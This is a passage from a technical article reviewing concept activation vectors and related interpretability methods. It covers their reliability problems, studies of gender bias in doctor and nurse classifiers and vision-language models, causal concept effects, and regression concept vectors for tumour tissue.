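The collections differ in content, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures. But classifier weights can also differ between two samples from the same collection. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measures this kind of noise for 1,036 concepts in language models. It splits each concept's example stories into two halves, fits a direction to each half, and checks how well the two directions agree. A similar split of ADE20k would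 show how much of the disagreement with Pascal is due to the change of collection.

Other kinds of explanation also changed with the collection of labelled pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a simple model that predicts the network's output from the objects labelled in a picture. For hockey arenas, the most important objects were a grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but a plaything and a road with Pascal. They also used the method of *Network Dissection* to label 123 neurons, and 60 received very different labels with the two collections. One was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

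They advise using examples that resemble the classifier's training data. This takes a lot of work because few large collections have concept labels, so someone would have to label more pictures.

A CAV also depends on the pictures without the concept, because it always describes a contrast between two sets of pictures. A label like "stripes" names only one side of that contrast. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, point out that analysts choose the pictures without the concept rather arbitrarily, and show that someone could manipulate a CAV through this choice. Relative CAVs deliberately use this dependence, for example by contrasting striped pictures with dotted and meshed ones.

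### Concepts that are hard to recognise

Explaining "bathroom" by "shower" assumes that the network can recognise showers. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers on a network's activations to detect each concept. They scored the classifiers by average precision, adjusted for how common each concept was. Average precision is high when pictures with the concept rank first. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in the Broden dataset and 37.5% for the scene classes that such concepts are used to explain. For a set of bird pictures, the figures were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. Bathrooms scored 43%, toilets 40% and showers 19%.

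The team concludes that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. That rule may be too strict, because a network could reliably recognise a bathroom by combining weak signs of a toilet, a shower and a bathtub, without detecting any of them well. Still, the results show that an explanation may name an object that the network detects poorly.

People have trouble recognising the concepts too. In one study, 125 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk marked which concepts were present in a picture and then guessed which of four classes the network would predict.

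| Explanation shown | Share of present concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 72% | 17 seconds | 65% |
| 16 concepts | 61% | 28 seconds | 63% |
| 32 concepts | 57% | 46 seconds | 64% |
| Example pictures only | – | 12 seconds | 60% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, based more on participants' preferences than on their performance. Participants guessed about equally well with 8 concepts and with 32. When they could choose, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. Most participants knew little about machine learning, so developers might accept longer lists. Concept explanations had only a small advantage over plain example pictures, which suggests that even a correct label may not help people much.

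### Red triangles and other overlaps

To study overlapping concepts, Nicolson and colleagues needed to know which properties their network used to classify pictures. They wrote a program called Elements that draws pictures containing several small shapes. It lets them set each shape's colour, brightness, size, outline, texture and position, choose which properties occur together, and define classes such as "striped triangles". A network has to use both stripes and triangles to identify that class accurately.

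One experiment used networks trained on three versions of a dataset. In the first, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally common, and the concept activation vectors (CAVs) for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. In the second, only triangles were red, but they could also have other colours, and the similarity was slightly positive. In the third, all triangles were red and no other shapes were, and the two CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for the same concept. When concepts are entangled in this way, a score for one partly reflects the other.

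In the second network, "red" got a misleadingly high TCAV score for "striped triangles", although colour is irrelevant to that class. The network recognised all 2,374 pictures with striped triangles in the test set, whatever their colour, so it did not need red. Nicolson and colleagues attribute the score to the overlap with "triangle". Perfect accuracy doesn't rule out a slight sensitivity to red, which could also produce a misleadingly high score because TCAV ignores the size of the sensitivity.

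The directions for concepts that exclude each other often had negative similarities. The direction for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green", so a step along it changes more than the named concept.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing the similarities between all the CAVs in a study and checking that they make sense. This costs almost nothing, but it only detects the problem. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, try to remove it by fitting all the directions together and adding a penalty for every pair that is not at right angles:

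total error = error in describing the concepts + α × (sum of squared deviations from right angles)

The number α sets the strength of the penalty. On photographs of celebrities labelled for 40 attributes, the penalty made the directions almost perfectly perpendicular, and on average they separated the concepts about as well as before. Separation improved for some attributes and worsened for others, most of all for "young". When α was very large, the directions no longer matched their concepts.

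The new, perpendicular directions were useful for editing. In an image generator, moving along the perpendicular "necktie" direction mostly added just the tie, while moving along the ordinary one also added moustaches and glasses to faces. Erogullari and colleagues also trained a network to associate a timestamp with blond hair, and often placed a white box in the same pictures. Removing the ordinary timestamp direction from the activations considerably lowered accuracy on clean pictures, but removing the perpendicular one worked well on pictures with and without timestamps.

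The method requires labels for every concept the analyst wants to separate. It also assumes that the concepts' directions should be perpendicular, which is doubtful if the aim is to describe the network. When red and triangles always occur together, a network may have no separate directions for them, and forcing them apart would then introduce a distinction that the network lacks.

Directions for different concepts can overlap even when there are enough examples to tell them apart. In one of the models in *From Stories to Features*, the directions for warmth and empathy had a similarity of 0.943, which puts them about 19 degrees apart. Yet for every concept in the three models studied, the distance to the nearest other concept was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise. With hundreds of examples, one can tell such directions apart reliably, but a step along the warmth direction still moves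 almost as far along the empathy direction.

### Different answers from different layers

The layer an analyst chooses can change the answer. In an Elements network, the TCAV score for "cross" indicated a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. The CAVs for shapes separated test pictures with over 93% accuracy in both layers, so a failure to encode the concept can't explain the contradiction. In ResNet-50, "striped" appeared to support "tiger" in a late layer and to have no effect in earlier ones.

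Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs consistent if a step along the first has the same effect on the later layer as a step along the second:

f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

Here a₁ and a₂ are a picture's activations in the two layers, v₁ and v₂ are the CAVs, and f is the part of the network between the layers. They prove that this can hold for all activations only if f is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats after every step of v₁. Real networks are unlikely to have this form. For "striped" in ResNet-50, ordinary CAVs matched better than random ones, but even a second vector optimised to match the first left some error. Two layers could fail the very demanding standard of exact consistency and still lead to the same conclusion about stripes.

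To measure how often results differ between layers, the team counted the layers in which a significant TCAV score was above the level for random directions. Their measure is 1 if all layers agree on the sign and 0 if they are evenly split. With nine layers above and one below, it would be 0.8. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of concepts and classes in ResNet-50. Even splits were rare, at 5.5% and 2.1% of cases, but the measure was 0.5 or less in 23% and 14%. An analyst who tests only one layer could therefore miss disagreement that testing several would reveal.

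*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tries to eliminate the disagreement between layers by merging their CAVs into one vector and translating it back into each layer. In GoogLeNet, the spread of the "dotted" score for zebras across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019. This drop is less impressive than it looks, because training directly penalises differences in TCAV scores between layers. The method also requires training a network for every layer, plus two more to align and merge the vectors.

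He and colleagues' merged vector does not always distinguish stripes from zigzags. In ResNet50V2, striped and zigzagged both had an average score of 0.597 for zebras, and in MobileNetV2 zigzagged scored slightly higher than striped. The scores agree across layers, but they don't show that stripes matter more than zigzags. If a network processes stripes differently in different layers, their method would also hide that difference.

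### Stripes on the left

In a convolutional layer, a CAV has separate weights for each position in the picture. So if the concept examples mostly show stripes in the centre, the direction may stand for "stripes in the centre".

Nicolson and colleagues showed this by computing the length of the weight vector at each position and drawing the lengths as a map. When the example pictures had stripes only on the left, the map was strong on the left and close to zero elsewhere. When the stripes could be anywhere, the average map was even.

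They also used this property to examine a network. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the CAV for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while the scores for stripes on the right were often no different from those of random directions. An ordinary CAV for stripes would not have shown that the network took position into account. An analyst who doesn't want the CAV to depend on position can easily reduce this dependence by flipping the example pictures at random, but this helps only if the bias comes from the pictures.

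### More pictures and more runs

Random variation between CAVs is the easiest defect to reduce. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of random pictures, so using four times as many halves the typical error. In Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, computing time grew in proportion to the number of random pictures, and the difference of averages gave the most stable directions for a given computing time. For uses that need the direction itself, such as editing activations, they recommend a single fit with as many random pictures as possible, instead of the repeated runs that suit TCAV scores.

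However, their theory keeps the concept examples fixed and varies only the random pictures, as does the repeated-run test of Kim and colleagues. If all 30 striped pictures show pinstriped suits, 500 runs will produce similar directions that partly represent "suit", and the test result will be significant. A typical concept in Broden has only about 50 examples, which take more work to collect than random pictures.

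Schnoor and colleagues, who proposed the gradual score in *α-TCAV*, tested the effect of enlarging a sample without removing its bias. They fitted directions for attributes of birds. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so an attribute's direction can partly represent the species. As a reference, the team computed a second direction by comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species and averaging the results. With more pictures, the random variation fell as expected, but for some versions of the score the error relative to this reference rose slightly. The estimates were converging on a direction that mixed attribute and species. Comparing within species would correct this, if enough labelled pictures of each species are available.

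More data also can't help if no single direction fits all cases. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) looked for the direction that most promotes a concept in a language model at a given point in a text. For most models, directions for the same concept in different contexts had a similarity below 0.2, and a direction taken from one context kept only 10% to 40% of its alignment in another. These directions were chosen for their effect on the output and are not CAVs, so the result does not carry over directly to a CAV for stripes. But it suggests that an average direction may describe few individual cases well.

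A simple check is whether the examples give similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) averaged the differences between paired examples to get a direction, then added it to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The more closely the individual differences aligned with their average, the more reliably this worked. The check needs no new data, but examples that all share the same bias would pass it.

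### A skin-cancer study re-examined

Nicolson and colleagues reviewed published studies that use CAVs, including several from medicine. They judged that six could have benefited from checking several layers, nine from checking for entanglement and eight from checking for dependence on position. The study by Ramaswamy and colleagues is in all three groups. This does not mean that the published results are wrong, and Nicolson and colleagues ran their own experiments to follow up only one of them.

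That study (Yan and colleagues, 2023) used CAVs from one layer of a skin-cancer classifier. Its data were not public, so Nicolson and colleagues trained a similar network on other pictures and added TCAV scores, which the original did not use. With random pictures as the contrast, the CAVs for medical signs such as irregular streaks were only 50% to 65% accurate (guessing would give 50%). Accuracy rose to 60% to 75% when the contrast pictures were ones that doctors had labelled as lacking the sign.

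In the second set of CAVs, the direction for regular blood vessels was more similar to the one for irregular blood vessels than to any other, although the two concepts are opposites. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this is because both were made with the same contrast pictures. Both directions may mostly have stood for "has visible blood vessels".

The TCAV scores for many of the medical signs agreed across layers, and irregular signs scored high for malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful scores. By contrast, the CAV for a ruler next to the lesion was accurate, but its score suggested a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in another. Its accuracy in the two layers differed by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to trust one layer over the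 other.

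## Correlation and cause: white coats, gender and the doctor classifier

A direction fitted to pictures of men at work may partly represent their clothes, which would make it hard to tell whether a classifier uses gender to recognise doctors. If most of the doctors in the pictures are men in white coats, the coat alone could produce a high score for "male", even if the classifier would treat a woman in the same coat the same way.

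### The doctor example at Google

The doctor classifier is a well-known illustration of what TCAV could reveal, but Google presented it as a hypothetical case. In their 2018 slides, Kim and colleagues asked whether gender was important to a doctor classifier, and illustrated the answer with TCAV scores for "women" and "not women". The example appears where the slides describe the method's goal, before the results, which concern captioned pictures, two general image networks and an eye disease.

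Google's chief executive used the example at the company's developer conference a year later. In *At I/O '19*, Pichai (2019) wrote that TCAV "could reveal" whether a model had mistakenly treated being male as important. In the speech, according to the transcript in The Singju Post, he asked the audience to "suppose" that the training pictures showed mostly men wearing coats and stethoscopes. The company's own report, *Inclusive Design showcased on opening day of Google I/O 2019* (Upadhyaya, 2019), adds that the coats were white. A press report, *Google I/O 2019* (Sawant, 2019), lists "white coat, stethoscope, male" as the factors that would show up.

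None of these accounts includes a measurement or the name of a network, and there appears to be no published TCAV score for "white coat". Upadhyaya and Sawant also credit TCAV with preventing or reducing bias, but it can only measure a network's sensitivity to a concept, so someone would still have to correct the network.

### Heat maps of doctors and nurses

The measured result comes from *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which used heat maps instead of concept scores. Grad-CAM starts from the units' maps in the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient of the class score over every position in a unit's map to get a weight for the unit. It then multiplies each map by its unit's weight, adds up the results and sets negative totals to zero. The regions that remain bright support the class.

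The team fine-tuned (further trained) VGG-16, a network already trained on everyday photographs, to tell doctors from nurses. The training pictures were the top 250 results for each class from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine, but its test accuracy was only 82%. It labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors, and the heat maps were bright on people's faces and hairstyles.

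In the search results, 78% of the doctor pictures showed men and 93% of the nurse pictures showed women. A rule that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right on 85.5% of such pictures. Selvaraju and colleagues added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network, which then reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set.

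They show maps from both networks for three pictures. Both networks got one picture right, but the first network's map highlighted the face and the retrained network's map highlighted the short sleeves of the nurse's uniform. In each of the other two, the first network mistook a doctor for a nurse, and its map highlighted the face and hair. The retrained network got both right, and its maps highlighted the white coat and the stethoscope.

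The errors are the best evidence that gender mattered, because a network that relied on gender would make these mistakes. The maps are weaker evidence, because a bright face could mean that the network used hair length, a beard or glasses, and three pictures are too few to describe a network. The improvement after retraining suggests that the imbalance caused some of the errors. However, the added pictures may have differed from the old ones in other ways, and it is unclear from the paper whether the 82% and the 90% come from the same test set.

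### Five networks with different shares of men

Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, ran a better-controlled version of the experiment. They labelled each picture of a doctor or nurse by gender and skin colour, and fine-tuned the network AlexNet five times, each time with a different share of men among the doctors and a matching share of women among the nurses. For each network, they examined 200 Grad-CAM maps and counted those that highlighted the face, head, hair or gender-specific headwear. They also computed TCAV scores for "men" and "women", using 100 example pictures for each.

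| Men among doctors in training | Accuracy, male doctors | Accuracy, female doctors | Maps on face, head or hair | TCAV score of "men" for doctor | TCAV score of "women" for doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81.0% | 62.8% | 19% | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 75% | 77.8% | 72.9% | 20% | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 79.4% | 82.2% | 16% | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 25% | 71.4% | 77.5% | 18% | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| 0% | 66.7% | 86.0% | 19% | 0.62 | 0.94 |

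The balanced network still produced biased-looking maps for 16% of the pictures, hardly fewer than the most biased networks. Someone who had only one network and its maps could not have told whether it was balanced or biased. The networks differed more clearly in how often such a map accompanied a wrong prediction. For female doctors, this happened in 7 of 8 cases when all the doctors in the training pictures were men, and in 1 of 6 cases in the balanced network. But anyone who knows the right answers and each person's gender can compare the accuracy for men and women, and Tong and Kagal concluded that this shows the degree of bias better than either kind of explanation.

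The TCAV scores followed the training mix more closely, but they exaggerated mild bias. With 75% men among the doctors, the average gap between the scores for "men" and "women" was 0.375, although accuracy was only 3.7 percentage points higher for the favoured gender. With 100% men, the accuracy gap rose to 19.4 points, but the gap in TCAV scores rose only to 0.44.

In the network trained only on male doctors and female nurses, "men" had a TCAV score of 1.00 for doctor but also 0.98 for nurse. TCAV examines one class score at a time, while the prediction depends on which of the two is higher. If a step towards "men" raises both class scores, the TCAV scores don't show which way the prediction would move.

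The second reason concerns the directions. Tong and Kagal say they fitted each gender's direction against pictures of the other gender, so the two directions should be nearly opposite, and the two scores for a class should add up to about 1. For doctors in the balanced network they add up to 1.71, and the paper does not explain why.

The team first tried portraits from Labeled Faces in the Wild as example pictures, but these worked poorly because the classifier's pictures showed whole bodies. The replacement pictures showed mostly white people, so the gender directions partly measured race.

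### Aprons and ping-pong balls

Kim and colleagues did publish findings about gender and race, but for ordinary objects. In GoogLeNet and Inception V3, the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the class "ping-pong ball" was sensitive to a particular race. Earlier researchers had noticed the link between ping-pong balls and race by looking at pictures, and TCAV quantified it.

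These results support the claim that the class scores are sensitive to the directions, but they don't show that an apron would get a lower score if a man wore it. Women in aprons may often stand in kitchens, and the "female" direction may include long hair or certain clothes. The concept scores were also relative, so they show which of the compared concepts had the most consistent effect, even if that effect was small. Testing whether gender makes a difference would require comparing pictures of men and women wearing the same apron in the same kitchen, which the paper doesn't report doing.

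### How a coat can make gender look important

A small example shows how a concept with no effect can get the highest possible score. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 if the person wears a white coat and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 for men and 0 for women. The doctor score equals the first unit, so the model uses only the coat. In the concept examples, 80% of the men and 20% of the women wear a white coat.

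The average activations are (0.8, 1) for the men and (0.2, 0) for the women. Subtracting them gives the direction for "male":

(0.8, 1) − (0.2, 0) = (0.6, 1)

The gradient of the doctor score is (1, 0) for every picture, since the score depends only on the coat. The conceptual sensitivity is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0.6. Scaling the direction to length 1 reduces this to 0.51, but it is still positive for every picture, so "male" has a TCAV score of 1.0. Yet changing a person's gender but not their coat would not change the doctor score.

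A fitted linear classifier may avoid this error. In the example, the second unit separates men from women perfectly, so a support vector machine would use only that unit, giving a direction of (0, 1) and a sensitivity of zero. This is the reverse of the earlier example with stripes and brightness, because brightness was unrelated to stripes, whereas coats are related to gender.

The classifier's advantage depends on how clearly the layer represents gender. Suppose the second unit varies within each group with a standard deviation of 0.2, perhaps because some faces are hard to see. Then the standard formula for the best linear boundary, which divides each difference by the variance within the groups, gives a direction of about (0.15, 0.99). With a standard deviation of 0.5, it gives (0.68, 0.73), because the coat is then almost as good a clue to gender as the face. Even in the first case,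 the sensitivity is slightly positive for every picture, and the TCAV score depends only on the sign, so it is 1.0 again.

### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, proposed measuring the effect of a concept directly. Been Kim was a co-author. For a concept c that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is

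E[f | do(c = 1)] − E[f | do(c = 0)]

Here f is the classifier's output for a picture, and E is the average over pictures. The notation do(c = 1) means adding the concept to a picture, if it is not already there, and leaving everything else unchanged.

Without the "do", the formula would compare pictures that happen to contain the concept with pictures that don't. In the coat example, the average doctor score is 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women, a difference of 0.6. With the "do", each person's gender changes but whether they wear a coat stays the same. If half the people are men, then half of all the people wear a coat, so the average score is 0.5 for either gender and the effect is zero. The calculation needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works when the model's activations are inaccessible.

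Goyal and colleagues first tested the measure on a classifier that distinguishes horizontal bars from vertical ones, because a program can easily redraw a bar in the other colour. When 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red, the network still learned to ignore colour. The causal effect of colour was zero, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

For photographs, they chose cases they could control. They pasted an object into pictures of bathrooms and showers and varied how often it appeared in each class. They also trained networks to tell women from men in celebrity photographs, with blond hair as the concept. The table's second column gives the share of pictures in each class that contain the concept. To get the reference effect, they changed the pictures directly, except for blond hair, where they used an image generator called StarGAN to change the hair colour.

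| Concept | Share in each class | Reference effect | Estimated effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Blond hair | 60% and 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Blond hair | 99% and 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

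The TCAV scores are on a different scale from the effects, and their neutral value is 0.5, so 0.76 is less extreme than it looks beside 0.00. The main result does not depend on the scale, because a TCAV score of 1.00 accompanied effects between 0.52 and 0.69 in the table and no effect in the bars with a 90% to 10% split.

Goyal and colleagues attribute the error to the correlation between concept and class in the training pictures, but that can't be the whole explanation. They report that colour had no importance under TCAV when both classes contained equal numbers of red and green bars. Schrouff and colleagues later found significant scores for colour in a set balanced the same way. Correlation makes the error more likely, but counting signs can produce it without any correlation.

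### Generators that change one thing at a time

To get the estimates in the table, Goyal and colleagues trained a generator called a variational autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds the picture from it. They also gave it the class and the concept as labels. To make a pair of pictures, they changed the concept label and kept the code and the class the same. They ran both pictures through the classifier and averaged the differences in its output over many pairs.

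A second version starts from a real photograph and generates only its counterpart, so it can explain individual predictions. For one celebrity with glasses, the probability of "woman" was 0.88 for the photograph and 0.40 for the generated picture without glasses. In the training pictures for that network, 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. The second version matched StarGAN closely for blond hair but was unreliable for the bars. In one set, it estimated an effect of 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39.

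The doctor classifier appears in the paper as a harder case that the experiments don't cover. The ideal test would replace each male doctor with a female doctor in the same clothes and position. A generator might fail at this because it learns from pictures in which the concepts are correlated. In the coat example, suppose it often removed the coat when turning a man into a woman, so that 80% of the generated men and 20% of the generated women wore one. The estimated effect of gender would then be 0.6 instead of zero, no better than the estimate from comparing the original pictures.

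Image generators have learned such correlations too. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) counted men and women in generated portraits of hospital staff. Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced 100 portraits of nurses, all of them women, and 100 of surgeons, 98 of them men. In a related model, Stable Diffusion XL, asking for a "beautiful" instead of a "neutral" portrait raised the number of women among 100 paramedics from 30 to 80. Specifying the gender as well might prevent this shift, but the user would still have to check that nothing else had changed.

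Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks. The first treats the class itself as the concept, which should have a large effect. On pictures of coloured digits, the effect was 0.152 out of a maximum of about 0.2. The second adds a random label, which should have no effect, and the estimate was 0.003. A generator that fails either check is probably unusable, but one that passes both could still remove coats along with men.

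For gender, it is also unclear what "everything else" includes. People recognise gender partly by hairstyle, which was bright in the first network's heat maps. The measured effect includes the influence of hair if the generated woman has longer hair than the man, but not if she keeps his short hair. Both are reasonable measurements of different effects, so researchers need to state which one they mean.

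### Replacing concept labels with class averages

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, try to remove the misleading correlation without generating any pictures. They assume that a hidden influence u, such as the setting of a photograph, affects both the picture and the concept label that people give it. The class y affects the label as well:

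c = f(y) + h(u) + noise

Bahadori and Heckerman replace each picture's concept label with the average label for its class. If u is unrelated to the class, this averaging turns the last two terms into constants and leaves only the part of the concept that depends on the class. They borrow the idea from economics and statistics, using the class as an instrumental variable, which is a variable related to the quantity of interest but not to the hidden influence.

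Bahadori and Heckerman tested this correction on concept bottleneck models. In artificial data with known answers, collecting more examples did not remove the bias, but the corrected labels brought the estimated concepts closer to the true ones. The correction was perfect only when the sample was large and the hidden influence and the class affected the data in completely separate ways. On bird photographs, the corrected labels improved both the ranking of concepts by importance and the accuracy of species predictions. They suggest using the same labels for TCAV.

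Their evidence that real labels need correcting is less certain. For 112 of the 312 bird attributes, a model predicted the label more accurately from the photograph than from the species. They took this as a possible sign of noise or hidden influences. But real differences between birds of the same species, such as those due to sex or age, could also explain it, since a photograph would show them and the species name would not.

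The method does not suit the doctor classifier. With the proportions in the search-engine pictures, "male" would become 0.78 for every doctor, including the women, and 0.07 for every nurse. "White coat" would also have one value for all doctors and another for all nurses, so the two concepts would carry the same information and no later analysis could tell them apart. The method assumes that the misleading influence is unrelated to the class, but in the doctor pictures gender and class are correlated. Comparing similarly dressed men and women within the same class would be more informative.

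### Health workers in vision-language models

Recent audits of occupational stereotypes mostly concern vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) examines four models of the CLIP type, which turn pictures and phrases into vectors that can be compared. For each of 33 health occupations, the team compared a phrase such as "Photo of a nurse" with faces from FairFace and looked at the 100 most similar faces. FairFace is a collection of 108,501 photographs balanced by race and labelled by gender and age.

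On average, 96% of the faces for "nurse" were female, while 82% of those for "cardiologist" and 68% of those for "surgeon" were male. The faces for "general practitioner" were more evenly split, at 56% male. Results often differed between the four models. The faces for "dermatologist" were 81% male in one model and 13% male in another, so we can learn little about one model by auditing another.

White coats are unlikely to explain the result, because the pictures show faces. But looking only at the top 100 can make a moderate difference look extreme. If women's faces scored half a standard deviation higher than men's on average for similarity to "nurse", the scores followed a bell curve, and the search covered the whole collection, about 85% of the top 100 would be women, even though the scores of most men and women would overlap. The audit also measures associations between faces and words,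 and doesn't test how the models would label a person at work.

Other models show a similar pattern when they have to choose between two occupations. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) gave models male and female faces and pairs of occupations, such as doctor and nurse. Gemma, Phi-3.5, DeepSeek and Molmo each showed a significant gender bias in at least 18 of 19 pairs.

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, used the opposite design, with the clothes visible and the gender hidden. They generated 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, with the people's faces missing or covered, and showed them to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Nurses were the only health workers in the set. Asked to describe what a nurse was doing, three of the models never mentioned gender, and the fourth mentioned it in under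 a tenth of cases. When made to guess, the four models answered "female" for 67%, 65%, 53% and 42% of the nurses, although 87% of nurses in the United States are women. For most of the other occupations in which women are the majority, "male" was the more common answer.

The team also measured gender associations inside the models. They translated the activations for each small patch of a picture into the space the model uses for words, found the 20 nearest words in a list of male and female terms, and calculated the balance between male and female words. Randomly swapping the words' gender labels reduced the signal by 98%, so the measure depends on the words' meaning.

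Changing the colour of the clothes from blue to pink substantially weakened the male association. This is close to a causal test because only the colour was meant to differ, but it measured an association inside the model rather than a prediction. The result also complicates the question about the white coat, because if a model associates some clothes with gender, its output can depend on gender through the clothes even when the face is hidden.

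The internal associations did not always match the answers. For babysitters, the associations were often female, yet the four models answered "male" for 72% to 97% of the pictures. Across occupations, male associations grew stronger towards the last layers, while female ones peaked in the middle of the network and then weakened. A concept score from a middle layer could therefore indicate the opposite gender to the model's answer.

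## A concept as a measured quantity: nuclei texture and tumour tissue

Most photographs clearly show stripes or clearly don't, so an analyst can treat stripes as either present or absent. But almost every tissue sample contains cell nuclei, and every nucleus has a size, a shape and a texture. Pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue under a microscope, judge how far the nuclei depart from normal. To build a concept activation vector (CAV) for "large nuclei", an analyst would have to choose a size cut-off, which could give two nuclei of almost the same size opposite labels.

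In *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018) fit the direction to a measurement instead and call the result a regression concept vector (RCV). They apply the method to a network that detects breast cancer in lymph node tissue and conclude that nuclei texture is relevant to its decisions.

### Measuring nuclei

Under the Nottingham system, pathologists grade a breast cancer by how well its cells still form tubes, how many cells are dividing, and how much the nuclei vary in size, shape and appearance (nuclear pleomorphism). In high-grade tumours, the nuclei are often large, irregular and hyperchromatic (unusually dark when stained).

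Graziani and colleagues represent pleomorphism with six measurements for each patch, a small square cut from a slide. Three describe form:

- the area of the nuclei
- their eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and close to 1 for a long, thin ellipse
- their Euler number, which is the number of separate pieces minus the number of holes

The other three describe texture and go back to a 1973 paper by Robert Haralick and colleagues. They use pairs of neighbouring pixels. Let p(i, j) be the share of pairs in which one pixel has brightness i and its neighbour has brightness j, and let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the brightness:

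contrast = Σ (i − j)² p(i, j)

angular second moment = Σ p(i, j)²

correlation = Σ (i − μ)(j − μ) p(i, j) / σ²

Contrast is high when brightness changes sharply from pixel to pixel. The angular second moment (ASM) is high when a few combinations of brightness make up most of the pairs, as in a uniform surface. Correlation is high when a pixel's brightness predicts its neighbour's well.

Suppose a nucleus has only two brightness levels, 0 and 1. If they alternate like the squares of a chessboard, the contrast is 1, the ASM is 0.5 and the correlation is −1. If one half is dark and the other light, the ASM is still about 0.5, but the contrast is close to 0 and the correlation is close to 1.

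"Correlation" here is the name of a texture measure. Graziani and colleagues also calculate a separate correlation, which measures whether a concept and the network's output rise and fall together. The texture measure is therefore called "texture correlation" from here on.

All six measurements are averages over the nuclei in a patch, so they are a poor match for pleomorphism. A patch in which half the nuclei cover 50 pixels and half cover 150 has the same average area as one in which they all cover 100, but only the first shows variation in size.

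### From a measurement to a direction

The analyst takes patches in which someone has outlined the nuclei, calculates a measurement c for each patch, and records the patch's activations a in one layer. A linear regression then predicts the measurement from the activations:

c = v · a + constant + error

Least squares finds the weights v that minimise the sum of the squared errors. These weights point in the direction in which the predicted measurement rises fastest, and scaling them to length 1 gives the RCV. The table shows four imaginary patches in a layer with two units.

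| Patch | Activations | Measured contrast | Predicted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 22 | 17 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 6 | 11 |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | 8 | 3 |

The best prediction of contrast is 10 plus 3 times the first activation plus 4 times the second. The weights (3, 4) have length 5, and dividing them by 5 gives the RCV for contrast, (0.6, 0.8). The quality of the fit, R², is the share of the variation in contrast that the prediction accounts for. The squared errors add up to 100 and the squared distances from the average contrast add up to 200, so R² = 1 − 100/200 = 0.5.

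Least squares predicts the measurement from the activations, just as a linear classifier predicts a label from them. An RCV may therefore differ from the direction in which a real change in texture would move the activations, the same fault that Pahde and colleagues found in CAVs.

Graziani and colleagues then calculate conceptual sensitivities as for a CAV, but with the RCV as the direction and the tumour probability instead of the raw score. To summarise them, they use the TCAV score and a new score:

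Br = R² × (mean of the sensitivities / standard deviation of the sensitivities)

"Br" stands for bidirectional relevance. A positive score means that more of the concept pushes the classifier towards "tumour" on average, and a negative score means the same for "non-tumour". Finally, the scores of all concepts are divided by the largest absolute value among them, so that they lie between −1 and 1. The following example has three test patches and two concepts.

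| | Contrast | Texture correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivities | −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | −0.01, −0.02, −0.03 |
| Mean | 0.2 | −0.02 |
| Standard deviation | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| R² | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Br before scaling | 0.33 | −1.2 |
| Br after scaling | 0.28 | −1 |
| TCAV score | 0.67 | 0 |

Graziani and colleagues introduced Br because TCAV doesn't account for the size of the sensitivities. But Br largely fails to as well, because multiplying all of a concept's sensitivities by ten also multiplies their standard deviation by ten. In the example, contrast has ten times the average effect of texture correlation, but texture correlation gets the more extreme score because its effect is more consistent. The scaling can also mislead, since one concept always scores 1 or −1, even if none of them matters much.

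Using the probability can also lower Br, which falls when sensitivities vary more between patches. If a step along the RCV changes the raw score equally in every patch, the probability still changes about 25 times as fast for a patch at 50% as for one at 99%.

### Scores for the tumour network

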